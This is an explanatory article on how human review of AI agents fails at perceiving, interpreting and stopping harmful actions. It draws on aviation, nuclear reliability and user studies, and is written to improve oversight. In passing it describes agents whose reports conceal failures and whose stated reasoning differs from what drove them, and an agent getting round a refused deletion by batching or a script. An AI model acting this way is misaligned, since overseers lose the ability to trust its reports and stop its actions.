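# Where human review of AI agents fails: noticing, judging and stopping a harmful action

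## What does a reviewer of an AI agent have to do?

Human review of an AI agent means that a person approves, watches or audits what the agent does. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as running commands, editing files or making purchases, without a person spelling out each step. A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until someone relies on it, but an agent may have deleted a file before anyone notices the mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents can silently edit or delete files, leak sensitive information, exploit software vulnerabilities and make unauthorised payments. They argue that testing before release cannot catch all of this, because developers build agents to be flexible and nobody can write down in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take. People therefore have to do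 much of the checking while the agent is running or after it has finished.

A reviewer is anyone who approves, watches or audits an agent's actions. Reviewers are often not specialists. Commercial agents ask their own users for approval, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, so the person who wants the task finished is also supposed to stop it when it goes wrong. In a larger organisation, the reviewer may be an on-call engineer, a security team or an auditor.

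Reviewers work mainly from the trace, the record of the agent's steps shown in the interface. A full trace can contain the model's written reasoning, its plan, the tools it called and the exact inputs to each, its exchanges with other software, and its final output. Mitchell and colleagues describe this material as dense, long, quick to accumulate, and spread over components that can change or disappear. The trace is also imperfect because part of it is the model's own account. Mitchell and colleagues cite work showing that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions and that its reports can conceal failures. A database log is better evidence of what happened to the database than the agent's summary is.

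A reviewer can approve an agent's actions in advance, monitor them live, or audit them afterwards. When approval is required, the agent waits for the reviewer's answer before acting. In principle she has time to think, but she has to predict the consequences from a proposal. In live monitoring, the agent keeps working unless she interrupts it. She can see some consequences as they appear, but the agent continues to act while she works out what they mean. In an audit, she reads the trace of a finished run, perhaps weeks later. She can see how everything turned out and take as long as she likes, but she can no longer prevent any harm the run caused. She can only repair the damage, where it is reversible, and change something to prevent a recurrence.

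*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, divides the work differently, by what the overseer can change. Real-time oversight means halting, modifying or overriding single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. Systemic oversight means reviewing many cases together, which leads to retraining or redesign, as when a designer notices that a model's accuracy is drifting. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual duties. Someone who approves an agent's commands one at a time is doing real-time oversight.

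Reviewers often let errors through, and the remedy depends on what went wrong. A reviewer who never saw the evidence may need a different screen. One who saw it but misread it may need training or a reference to check against. One who understood it but could not stop the agent needs a stop button that works.

### A delete command aimed at the wrong database

Suppose a company that sells concert tickets keeps two databases, one with real orders and a copy with made-up customers that the developers use for testing. An engineer tells an agent to clear out old test records. The agent gets the database address from the project's configuration file, writes a command to delete every order from before January, and asks for permission to run it. The address belongs to the live database, because a colleague changed the file last week while investigating a bug and forgot to change it back.

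The command would do exactly what the engineer asked if it ran against the test copy. The only problem is that it points somewhere else, and the permission prompt shows the command but not its target.

The engineer therefore has to see the address, `orders-main`, which is about forty lines up in the trace, at the step where the agent read the configuration file. Alternatively, she could query the database for the number of rows the command would delete. She would find 212,000, while the test copy holds only a few thousand. From either fact, she has to judge that this is the live system and that the command would destroy real customers' orders. Then she has to refuse, and the refusal has to hold. The command must not run, and the agent must not delete the same rows another way, such as with a script.

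Any of these can fail even when the others work. Suppose the engineer knows which address is live and has a working Deny button, but reads only the command and doesn't scroll up to the address. She approves the command, and the orders are lost. The same happens if she scrolls up but misses the address because the interface has collapsed the file-reading step, or because the address is in a block of forty settings.

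Or suppose she has the evidence but misreads it. She might see `orders-main` and take it for the main test server, because that is what the name meant at her last job. Or she might ask for the row count, get 212,000, and conclude that somebody's load test left a lot of junk data behind.

She may also see the address, understand the problem and press Deny, but some rows are deleted anyway because the agent split the job into batches and a blanket approval she gave earlier covered the first few. In live monitoring, the problem can be worse, because the database may keep executing a command it has already received after she presses Stop and the agent halts. If she first sees the action in an audit the next morning, she may understand everything but be unable to restore the rows because the company's backups stopped working in March.

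These are failures of perception, interpretation and intervention. Perception succeeds when the evidence that would reveal the problem is available and the reviewer looks for it and notices it. Interpretation succeeds when she judges correctly what that evidence means. Intervention succeeds when her attempt to refuse, stop, correct or undo the action works. Because the stages come in order, a failure at one stage leaves us unable to tell whether the reviewer would have succeeded at the later ones. The engineer who skimmed past the address, for example, might also have misread it if she had seen it.

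Every version so far is a miss, a harmful or faulty action that the review did not prevent or correct. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, in which the reviewer treats a sound action as faulty. If the address had been the test copy's and the engineer had refused because the word DELETE made her nervous, that would have been a false alarm. A single false alarm does little harm here. But an engineer who refuses every deletion gets no use out of the agent, so anyone judging a measure that reduces misses also has to count the false alarms it adds.

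### Where the three stages come from

Earlier research, mostly on pilots and machine operators, contains several similar splits. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied how pilots keep track of what is going on around them, called that ability situation awareness and described three levels of it: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot reads the altimeter, understands that the aircraft is below its assigned height, and foresees that it will not clear the ridge. Endsley treated action as a separate, later step, so none of her levels corresponds to intervention. Comprehension and projection both fall under interpretation. For the engineer with the delete command, recognising the live database and foreseeing the loss of the orders are practically one judgement.

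In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), Debra Jones and Endsley used the levels to classify awareness errors in reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of incidents reported by pilots and other aviation staff. Failures of perception made up 76% of the errors, failures of comprehension about 20% and failures of projection about 3%.

The 76% includes much more than cases in which pilots were not paying attention. It also covers information that the system never supplied, which accounted for about 13% of all the errors, and information that was hard to make out, that the pilot misread, or that the pilot took in and then forgot. Failure to look at available data accounted for about 35%. The sample is also skewed, because it consists of incidents that people chose to report and that Jones and Endsley found by searching for the term "situational awareness".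 There is no strong reason to expect the proportion to carry over to AI agents. A trained pilot usually knows what an altimeter reading means, but a line in an agent's trace can be hard to understand, so errors of interpretation may well make up a larger share there.

The action end of the split draws more on *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, in which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They used a simple model in which people take in information, work out what it means, decide, and act. Each step has a matching kind of automation (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, carrying it out), and a designer can automate each to a different level. They also warned that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace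 it. For example, an agent automates all four steps, and a human reviewer then goes through a compressed version of the same steps to check it. In that version, deciding and acting both count as intervention, because once the engineer knows that the command points at live orders, there is little left to decide. A reviewer who understands the danger and approves anyway has therefore failed at intervention, even if every button worked.

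A permission prompt is a kind of warning, and research on warnings has long had to deal with people who regularly read a warning, understand it and carry on. Studies of product labels and alarms commonly follow the reader from attention to comprehension to behaviour. To account for people who understand a warning but ignore it, a well-known version of this sequence, the psychologist Michael Wogalter's communication-human information processing model, puts beliefs and motivation between comprehension and behaviour.

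### The conditions for each stage

Gaube and colleagues turn the same ideas into something close to a checklist for AI systems. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to make harm less likely and less severe. They describe monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify acting.

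To monitor an AI agent, an overseer has to be able to get the relevant cues in time, detect them and interpret them. Monitoring gets worse when cues are hidden, late or scattered over several systems. Even when the cues are available, a bad interface, too little time or a lapse of attention can make her miss them. Once she detects them, she has to judge how likely and how serious the problem is. Her prior beliefs, her experience and the consequences she expects if she is wrong all affect that judgement.

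To intervene, an overseer must be able to act and must have a feasible intervention available. For Gaube and colleagues, being able to act includes having the authority, skill and willingness to do so, understanding the situation correctly and, where several people share the duty, coordinating with the others. To be feasible, an intervention must exist, address the risk in the circumstances and not take too much effort, time or money.

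| Stage | Preconditions in Gaube and colleagues | In the database example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Information available; information detected | The interface gives access to the address, and the engineer notices it |
| Interpretation | Information interpreted | She recognises the address as the live database |
| Intervention | Overseer able to act; intervention feasible | She has the authority and the will to refuse, and refusing keeps the command from running |

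The fit is good but imperfect in two ways. First, Jones and Endsley placed both availability and detection under perception, although availability depends mostly on the system and detection mostly on the person. A perception failure therefore need not be anyone's lapse. The engineer can't detect an address that the interface never lets her see, however vigilant she is, so it is worth recording whether availability or detection failed when the evidence allows. Second, Gaube and colleagues list a correct understanding of the situation as part of the ability to act, which would let one misjudgement count twice. The three-stage scheme counts it once, as a failure of interpretation.

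Their framework is also conceptual. They tried out a documentation template based on it in hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, the template exposed a design flaw in which each of two designated overseers could leave the responsibility to the other. This is some evidence that the categories are useful for planning, but it doesn't show how often each precondition fails in practice.

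### Sorting the borderline cases

The boundary between perception and interpretation is the hardest to draw. Suppose the engineer never asked for the row count, though one line would have fetched it and the number would have revealed the problem. Her not seeing the number seems like a failure of perception. But she didn't look for it because it hadn't occurred to her that the command might point at the wrong place, which seems more like a failure of interpretation.

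Failing to obtain the revealing evidence counts as a failure of perception, whatever the reason. A programmer fails in this way if he approves a change without running the test that would have exposed the bug, and so does a content moderator who judges a clip without playing the part that breaks the rules. If the reviewer noticed the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, the failure is one of interpretation. If she drew the right conclusion but the harmful action still went through, it is one of intervention. Where several things went wrong, the earliest determines the type of failure.

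This rule counts some failures of expertise as failures of perception, because choosing what to test takes understanding, often more than reading the result does. That makes the perception stage look worse than it otherwise would. The rule is still practical, because people can often check in a log whether a reviewer opened the file or ran the query. It is much harder to establish why she did not, and her own explanation afterwards may be a reconstruction. A rule based on causes would probably be more accurate, but two people applying it to the same incident would often disagree.

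An engineer who does not know that configuration files matter can scroll past one even when it is highlighted, so the label "perception" does not mean that a brighter display would have solved the problem.

### What the stages leave out

A person can be capable of all three stages and still be a poor reviewer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) holds that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk, and roughly covers perception and interpretation. Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference, which corresponds to most of intervention. In the paper's terms, an overseer has only a "pseudo-option" if her stop button malfunctions or her workplace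 ignores her actions by default.

Self-control and fitting intentions don't belong to any one stage. Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. Someone who is badly short of sleep may lack it. So may someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, if the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander. The problem is then the job, and telling the overseer to concentrate will not help much.

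An overseer has fitting intentions if they actually want to reduce the risk. The paper's starkest example is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overwrites the results when it ranks people of colour highly. This person can notice what the system does, understand it and change it, but uses those abilities to do harm. A more ordinary problem is a conflict of roles. The paper describes a human resources manager who has to guard against unfairness in hiring while also inviting only the best candidates, and who faces a dilemma when these duties conflict. Users who review their own agents are in a similar position, because every refusal delays the work they wanted done. Accountability can also backfire. Having to explain their decisions may make overseers more attentive, but an overseer who must file a report after each intervention may let a doubtful output pass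 to avoid the report.

The three-stage scheme captures such problems only through their effects. If an engineer is too tired to scroll up the trace, that counts as a perception failure. If she recognises the live database but approves the action because she wants to go home, that counts as an intervention failure. So does a colleague's broken Deny button, although the two problems need completely different remedies. Investigators can use the stage to decide where to look for the cause, but they still have to find it.

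The conditions also affect who is to blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. If the engineer had no way of seeing the address, then on this account she was not morally responsible for the deletion, even though she approved it. Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

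Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking, can also cause failures at more than one stage. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". If the engineer seeks too little information, she doesn't open the configuration file and fails at perception. If she processes too little of what she sees, she reads `orders-main`, assumes that the agent must have had a reason for choosing it, and fails at interpretation. A finding of automation bias therefore identifies a likely cause of the failure, but not the stage at which it occurred.

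The bias is especially likely with systems that work reliably, according to Sterz and colleagues, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, this can become a habit that the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". An engineer whose agent has handled two hundred deletions correctly has some reason to skim the next one. Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before forming their own. This applies to approval prompts, which present the agent's decision first.

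### The abilities in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, sets similar requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must deliver such systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Monitoring corresponds mainly to perception, interpreting the output to interpretation, and overriding and interrupting to intervention. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, as Sterz and colleagues observe, because the law deals with actions more than with motives. These requirements do not apply yet. Under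 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 and gives late technical standards as one reason, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that count as high-risk under the product legislation in Annex I. Even then, an agent that tidies a ticket seller's test data would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

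## How can one tell which stage failed?

One deleted database shows only that one review failed. To decide what to change, an organisation needs to know how often reviews succeed at each stage and how those rates combine.

The three stages work like a chain. Let p₁ be the pass rate for perception, meaning the share of harmful actions for which the reviewer notices the revealing evidence. Let p₂ be the share of noticed problems that she judges correctly, and p₃ the share of correctly judged problems that she manages to stop. The chance of catching a harmful action is then:

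P(caught) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Each rate is conditional on success at the stage before it. If p₂ is 0.5, reviewers misjudge half of the problems they notice, which may be far fewer than half of all problems.

Suppose 100 harmful actions come up for review and the pass rates are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. Reviewers notice the evidence in 60 cases, understand it in 30 and stop the action in 24.

| Stage | Cases that reach it | Pass rate | Cases lost | Total caught if this stage alone were perfect |
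|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 100 | 0.6 | 40 | 40 |
| Interpretation | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 48 |
| Intervention | 30 | 0.8 | 6 | 30 |

More cases fail at perception than at any other stage, but perfecting interpretation would help more. All 100 cases go through perception, while only the ones reviewers notice reach interpretation, so more can fail at perception even though its pass rate is higher. If reviewers noticed the 40 cases they now miss, they would still misread 20 and fail to stop another 4, which leaves 16 extra catches. If they correctly interpreted the 30 cases they now misread, they would fail to stop only 6, which leaves 24.

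"Which stage fails most often?" is therefore an ambiguous question. In the example, perception accounts for the most misses, but interpretation has the highest failure rate among the cases that reach it. Perfecting a stage divides the overall catch rate by that stage's pass rate, so perfecting the stage with the lowest pass rate would raise the catch rate most, regardless of its position in the chain.

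Real fixes don't make a stage perfect, though, and some stages are easier to improve than others. If a redesigned prompt could raise perception from 0.6 to 0.9, reviewers would catch 36 of the 100. If the best available training raised interpretation only from 0.5 to 0.6, they would catch about 29. Ignoring cost, the prompt would be the better choice.

Pass rates for later stages are also harder to measure because fewer cases reach those stages. In this example, only 30 of the 100 cases reach the intervention stage. Reviewers stopped 24 of them, which is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

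### Sensitivity and the threshold for refusing

This model counts only harmful actions, so a reviewer who refused every action would have a perfect record. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made on noisy evidence, also counts the sound actions. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who oversee AI. They separate a person's sensitivity (how well she can detect errors) from her response bias (her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives).

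The calculation needs the hit rate, H, which is the share of faulty actions that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of sound actions that she rejects. In the theory, every action gives her some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The amount varies and is higher on average for faulty actions, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version, the amounts in each group follow a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. She rejects an action when the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

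Sensitivity and bias then follow from H and F:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. The sensitivity d' is the distance between the two groups' averages. The bias c is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between those averages, and a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to reject.

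Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each catch half of the errors, but Ana rejects 2% of sound actions and Ben rejects 20%. Ana's d' is 0 − (−2.05), or about 2.05, and her c is about 1.03. Ben's d' is about 0.84 and his c is about 0.42.

Ana can tell faulty actions from sound ones fairly well, but she refuses only when the evidence is strong. If she moved her criterion to the midpoint, she would catch about 85% of errors and reject 15% of sound actions. It would make sense to ask why she waits for strong evidence. She may have to write a report after each refusal, or she may think errors are rarer than they are. Ben would have to reject about 57% of sound actions to catch the same 85% of errors. Telling him to be stricter would mostly produce more refusals, so he needs clearer evidence or help in understanding it.

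Whether Ana should lower her threshold depends on how common harmful actions are and on what is at stake. Suppose she reviews 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. At present she catches 50 of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 198 sound ones. At the midpoint she would catch about 85 and wrongly refuse about 1,500. The change is probably worthwhile if the actions delete customer records, but not if they rename files.

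Neither measure identifies a single stage. A low d' can come from a failure of perception or interpretation, since faulty actions look like sound ones whether the reviewer overlooks the evidence or misreads it. A high c can come from interpretation or intervention. Ana may have concluded that a doubtful action was probably fine, or she may have thought it was probably harmful and let it through anyway. H and F alone are not enough to tell these two cases apart.

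They are still much more informative than accuracy. If 1% of actions are harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on AI assistance, which often measures how accurate people are and how often they agree with the AI. Neither measure shows whether a design has changed how much evidence people require before they decide.

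An experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such a hidden change can be, although its overseers were language models, not people. Five models each judged 19 restaurant recommendations, both in a correct version and in one that broke exactly one of the user's criteria. The models could always see the customer review that exposed the violation. The researchers varied the claims of careful checking in the accompanying trace, from no trace at all to a long one explicitly stating that the criterion in question had been verified.

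The overseer models rejected 99.3% of the faulty recommendations when there was no trace and 100% with the most elaborate one, so the traces did not lead them to accept faulty recommendations. But as the traces became more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Anyone who tested that model only on faulty recommendations would have thought it nearly perfect. The two most advanced models hardly changed. We can infer little from these percentages about human reviewers, who may well react to a confident trace in the opposite way, but an experimenter could use the same design with people.

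### Measuring each stage

Chen and colleagues used seeded cases, which are known errors placed among the cases under review. Without seeding, if 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, an organisation has to check about 2,000 reviewed actions to find 20 errors, and it may never learn of the ones everybody missed. Seeding gives it the right answers in advance, so it can calculate H. To calculate F, it also needs cases known to be sound.

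A missed seed doesn't show which stage of the review failed. A caught seed can also mislead, because a reviewer may reject a faulty action for an irrelevant reason, such as alarm at the word DELETE. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether each rejection named the criterion that the recommendation violated, and 98% of the catches did. Asking human reviewers for their reasons would allow the same check, though it might also make them more careful than usual.

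Seeds also have to resemble real errors, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows what the undetected errors look like. Reviewers may become more alert if they know they are being tested or if seeds are much more common than real errors. Some organisations might use seeds to keep reviewers attentive, but the extra alertness distorts the measurement. A seeded command must also be harmless if the reviewer approves it, for instance because it runs against a disposable copy of the database.

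Logs of what the reviewer opened, searched for, clicked and decided are the easiest way to find out where a review failed. If the only evidence was in a collapsed step that she never expanded, she can't have noticed it. Logs are also the best evidence about intervention, because they can show whether she pressed Deny and whether the command ran anyway. But they are weak evidence that she did notice something. If a step stayed open for two minutes, she may have been reading it carefully or doing something else. Approval rates alone are misleading, since a high rate could reflect either a careless reviewer or a reliable agent.

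A log of the agent's actions is also not enough to reconstruct what the reviewer saw. *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) reports that US air traffic investigators could not review an incident as the controller had seen it until the aviation authority built a system that replayed recorded radar data in sync with the recorded radio traffic. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a record of which parts of the trace were on screen, which were collapsed and when each appeared.

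Eye tracking is a more direct measure of noticing. A camera estimates where the reviewer's gaze rests and for how long, so an experimenter can tell whether she looked at the line containing `orders-main`. If her eyes never came near the line, she almost certainly did not read it. Looking at the line is weaker evidence that she noticed the name, because people can look straight at something without taking it in. Gaze also gives little indication of what she thought the name meant, since a long look could mean suspicion, confusion or boredom.

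Another method is to pause the task and question the reviewer. Endsley and Rodgers showed 20 experienced controllers replays of real incidents in which aircraft had come too close to each other. Each replay covered the ten minutes before the error. The screen went blank without warning two minutes before the error and again as it occurred. Each time, the controllers had to mark the aircraft's positions on an empty map, give details such as altitude and heading, and say which pairs of aircraft had lost their required separation or were about to lose it.

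The questions about altitude and position test perception, and the one about separation tests interpretation. An experimenter could test a reviewer the same way at an approval prompt by hiding the trace and asking which database the command addresses, then what would happen to customers if it ran. A reviewer who answers only the first question correctly has probably failed at interpretation.

Wrong answers are hard to interpret. A reviewer who answers a question about an address incorrectly may have noticed the address and forgotten it, or may never have needed it. Endsley and Rodgers found that air traffic controllers under a high workload seemed to pay less attention to some aircraft and details to keep track of more important ones, so a gap in their knowledge could reflect sensible priorities. The questions can also teach people what to look for next time. The controllers were watching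 a replay and could not redirect any aircraft, so their answers don't show whether they would have intervened.

Thinking aloud gives the most direct view of how a reviewer interprets what she sees. She voices her thoughts as she works, and if she says "orders-main, that's the test server", the experimenter knows she saw the name but misunderstood what it referred to. If she doesn't mention the name, that is much weaker evidence that she missed it, because people do not voice everything they notice. Talking also slows the work, and being asked to explain each step may lead her to find a problem she would otherwise have missed. Asking for the explanation afterwards avoids these effects, but her account may then be neater than her actual thinking was.

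The remaining method is to tell reviewers where to look and see what changes. It is the only one of the six that tests a remedy and not just a symptom. Imagine four groups of reviewers who get the same 100 harmful actions:

- One group sees the ordinary trace and catches 24.
- A group with the revealing line highlighted catches 40.
- A group that also reads a correct explanation of the line catches 80.
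- A group that gets all this and a Deny button that always works, with no penalty for using it, catches 100.

The experimenter can now recover the pass rates from the results alone. They are 24/40 (0.6) for perception, 40/80 (0.5) for interpretation and 80/100 (0.8) for intervention.

A reviewer who sees a highlighted line will suspect that something is wrong with it, so she may catch more harmful actions because she is readier to refuse, rather than because she notices more. The experimenter should therefore highlight equally prominent lines in sound actions and check whether false alarms rise too. Because the reviewer doesn't have to search for the highlighted line, she also has more time to think than she would in ordinary work.

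Chen and colleagues made a similar change when they labelled each customer review with the restaurant it described. Before the labels were added, the stated reason for about 60% of the false alarms was that the evidence could not be connected to a restaurant. The labels eliminated that reason, but some models still rejected correct recommendations. Changing one thing about the display thus distinguished missing context from a general tendency to reject.

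### How nuclear regulators estimate human error

Nuclear safety engineers have worked on this problem for longer. A risk assessment of a power plant needs probabilities for events such as "the operators fail to start emergency cooling in time", and the field of human reliability analysis provides them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a current method in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022).

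Analysts who use it break a task into detection, understanding, decision-making and action execution, and add coordination between teams if there are several. Detection roughly matches perception, understanding roughly matches interpretation, and decision-making and action execution together make up most of intervention. Each failure is conditional, as in the chain model, so analysts estimate the probability of misunderstanding a situation assuming that the operators have already detected the cues correctly.

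They then combine the error probabilities with this rule:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃)…

This rule is the chain model stated in terms of errors instead of successes. In the earlier example, the error probabilities are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, so the rule gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.76, which matches the 76 misses. Adding the three would give 1.1, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The mistake would be harder to spot in a control room, where the error probabilities are small. For example, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.005 add up to 0.035, which is almost the same as the rule's answer.

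Analysts estimate each probability by starting from a base value, which depends on how familiar the situation is, how complex the task is and, for some functions, how complete and reliable the information is. They then adjust it for up to 17 other conditions, such as fatigue, training and the design of the displays. Each condition has a weight, and analysts multiply the base value by 1 plus the sum of the amounts by which the weights exceed 1. With invented numbers, a base probability of 0.01, a weight of 3 for a poor display and a weight of 2 for fatigue would give 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 1), or 0.04. If the operators had a good chance of correcting the error, the analyst could divide the result by a recovery factor.

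Unlike the simple chain, the NRC's method includes a term for time, because operators may do everything correctly and still finish too late. The analyst estimates P(t), the probability that the time required exceeds the time available, and combines it with the other error probabilities by the same rule. If the reviewers in the example also had a 10% chance of running out of time, their overall failure probability would rise from 76% to about 78%. The NRC recommends a skewed distribution for the time required, because a few crews take much longer than the typical one. The time term seems especially relevant to live monitoring, where an agent may finish deleting a table while the reviewer is still working out what it contains.

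The numbers do not transfer to AI agents. They mainly describe trained crews who follow written procedures and check each other's work, whereas someone approving an agent's command is often alone and may have no procedure. The data are thin even for nuclear plants. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *The NRC's New Human Reliability Analysis Method IDHEAS-ECA*, acknowledge that turning the data into probabilities took interpolation, reasoning and engineering judgement. Where studies showed that a condition affected performance but did not report error rates, NRC staff assigned it a weight of 1.1 or 1.2 pending better data.

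The NRC's boundaries also differ from those of the three-stage scheme. In its method, incomplete information counts towards failures of understanding, not detection, whereas Jones and Endsley placed missing information under perception. The NRC also assigns the search for further information to understanding when operators have acquired the first cues but can't make sense of them. Under the rule that failing to obtain the revealing evidence is a perception failure, an engineer who found the address puzzling but never asked for the row count would fall under perception. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact of a case and still assign it to different stages, so counts from different fields are comparable only after checking the definitions.

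### Where the chain model breaks down

Reviewers may repeat stages or go through them out of order. If the engineer only half understands a clue, she may go back to earlier parts of the trace to look for more. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a control loop in which an intervention changes the system and gives the overseer new information. If the engineer denies the deletion and the agent tries again with a script, she has to do a second review, which can also fail at any stage.

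A reviewer's second look at an action is unlikely to be independent of the first. If it were, a reviewer with a 24% chance of catching a harmful action on each look would have a 42% chance over two. But an engineer who believes that `orders-main` is the test server will probably still believe it on the second look. The NRC's guidance on recovery states that "there are no truly independent opportunities to correct the errors". It allows analysts to include recovery in their estimates only if the error is still correctable, a cue reveals it, somebody is responsible for noticing the cue and enough time remains. A message that the agent has deleted 212,000 rows is a clear cue, but the error can't be corrected if the company has no working backup.

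For this reason it is better to record each opportunity to catch an error separately than to give the whole incident one label.

A harder difficulty is that the pass rates depend on each other. Multiplying them gives the actual catch rate, provided that each rate is conditional on passing the previous stage and that lucky catches are excluded. Predicting the effect of a fix also requires assuming that the newly noticed problems would be as easy to understand as those reviewers already notice, and they may well be harder. Suppose reviewers could correctly interpret only a quarter of the 40 problems they currently overlook. Perfect perception would then raise catches from 24 to 32 rather than to 40, which halves its benefit. The highlighting experiment avoids this assumption by measuring the result directly.

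A fix at one stage can also damage another. Showing all forty configuration settings in the approval prompt might raise perception from 0.6 to 0.7. But if the extra reading left less time to think, interpretation might fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and reviewers would then catch about 22 harmful actions instead of 24. A later stage can also affect an earlier one. Reviewers who learn that nobody acts on their refusals have little reason to keep looking for problems, so a failure of intervention may eventually look like a failure of perception in the logs.

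A single error often has several causes. Endsley and Rodgers cite an analysis of air traffic errors in which investigators linked 59% of the errors to the radar display, 36% to communications, 15% to coordination, 13% to the posting of flight data and 3% to briefings at shift changes. The shares total 126% because some errors had more than one cause. Endsley and Rodgers caution that such records often rest on incomplete or biased interviews conducted afterward, and that different investigators usually handle different cases. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* that the label "human error" tends to obscure the underlying causes.

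Assigning each miss to the earliest failed stage makes the stages' shares add up to 100%, but it can lead investigators to the wrong remedy. If the engineer overlooks the address and the Deny button is also broken, neither highlighting the address nor repairing the button would have saved the orders on its own. To find out what would have prevented a miss, investigators therefore have to test the later stages too, even when the review never reached them.

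## Where do people fail when checking an agent's work?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded in detail how 36 people checked short Python programs written by a coding agent. Some of the programs contained silent defects, errors that the checks shown to the reviewer do not reveal. Participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In most of the cases they missed, they checked the program in a way that could not have exposed the defect.

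### Six programs from a coding agent

The tasks resembled features of a gym's booking software, such as merging class times or totalling members' bills. For each task, participants read a list of requirements and asked the agent to write a single function. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, or question the agent. Before moving on, they had to make the program pass a set of automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

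Participants did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a visible defect. The order varied between participants. The visible defects were crude, such as returning an empty list. They made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained why. Participants readily identified these defects, but they were hard to miss because participants were not supposed to continue until the checks passed.

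The silent defects took more thought to find. In the billing task, the program should have subtracted refunds from a member's total, but it ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this. A test with a cancelled charge would not expose it either, because the program was right to ignore cancelled charges. But if a participant entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund, the program would return $50 instead of zero.

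| Task | Silent defect | What reveals it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class starting exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | Readings out of time order | 4 of 12 |
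| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | The same tag in different capitals | 6 of 12 |
| Total members' bills | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. Success rates ranged from 1 in 12 to 9 in 12 across the defects, so the average depends as much on which defects the researchers chose as on the people looking for them. The hardest defect was a one-character error, a `<=` where the code needed a `<`. Pilot sessions had not shown that the tasks would differ so much in difficulty.

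### Where the reviews broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used logs of test runs, code edits and messages to the agent to trace how far each of the 71 reviews got. Participants did more than run the mandatory checks in 65 reviews. In 40, they examined a risk that came from the task's own requirements, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that revealed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, at least one of them by reading the code.

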